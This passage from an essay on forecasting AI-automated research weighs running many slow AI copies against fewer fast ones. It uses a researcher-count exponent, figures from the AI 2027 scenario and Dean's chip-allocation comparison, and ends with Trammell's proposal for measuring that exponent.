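AI 2027 reaches a higher figure from similar inputs. In its scenario, 300,000 AI copies running at 50 times human speed make algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast, even though a shortage of computing power for experiments slows them. Earlier in the scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed makes progress only 4 times as fast, because coding is just one part of research.

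None of these estimates separates speed from numbers, but the slow-corporations essay does so by assuming that effective labor grows only as the number of researchers to the power 0.3. Under this assumption, a company that grows from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 has 50 times as many researchers but only 3.2 times the effective labor, while making researchers think 50 times as fast gives 50 times the effective labor.

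With this assumption we can compare Dean's two arrangements of a thousand chips. The slow one has 440 times as many copies, and the fast one runs each copy 30 times as fast. At an exponent of 0.3, the extra copies are equivalent to only a 6-fold speedup, so the fast arrangement is better even though it produces a fifteenth as many tokens. At 0.7, the exponent that the essay uses for smaller companies, they are equivalent to a 71-fold speedup, so the slow arrangement is better. The two are equal at an exponent of 0.56, or 0.40 if messages between chips limit the fast copies to 515 tokens per second. Dean expects speed and the number of copies to be preferred roughly equally during 2027, with a slight shift towards speed in 2028 as additional copies become less useful.

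Nobody has measured this exponent for AI researchers, and Trammell writes that the subject has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.
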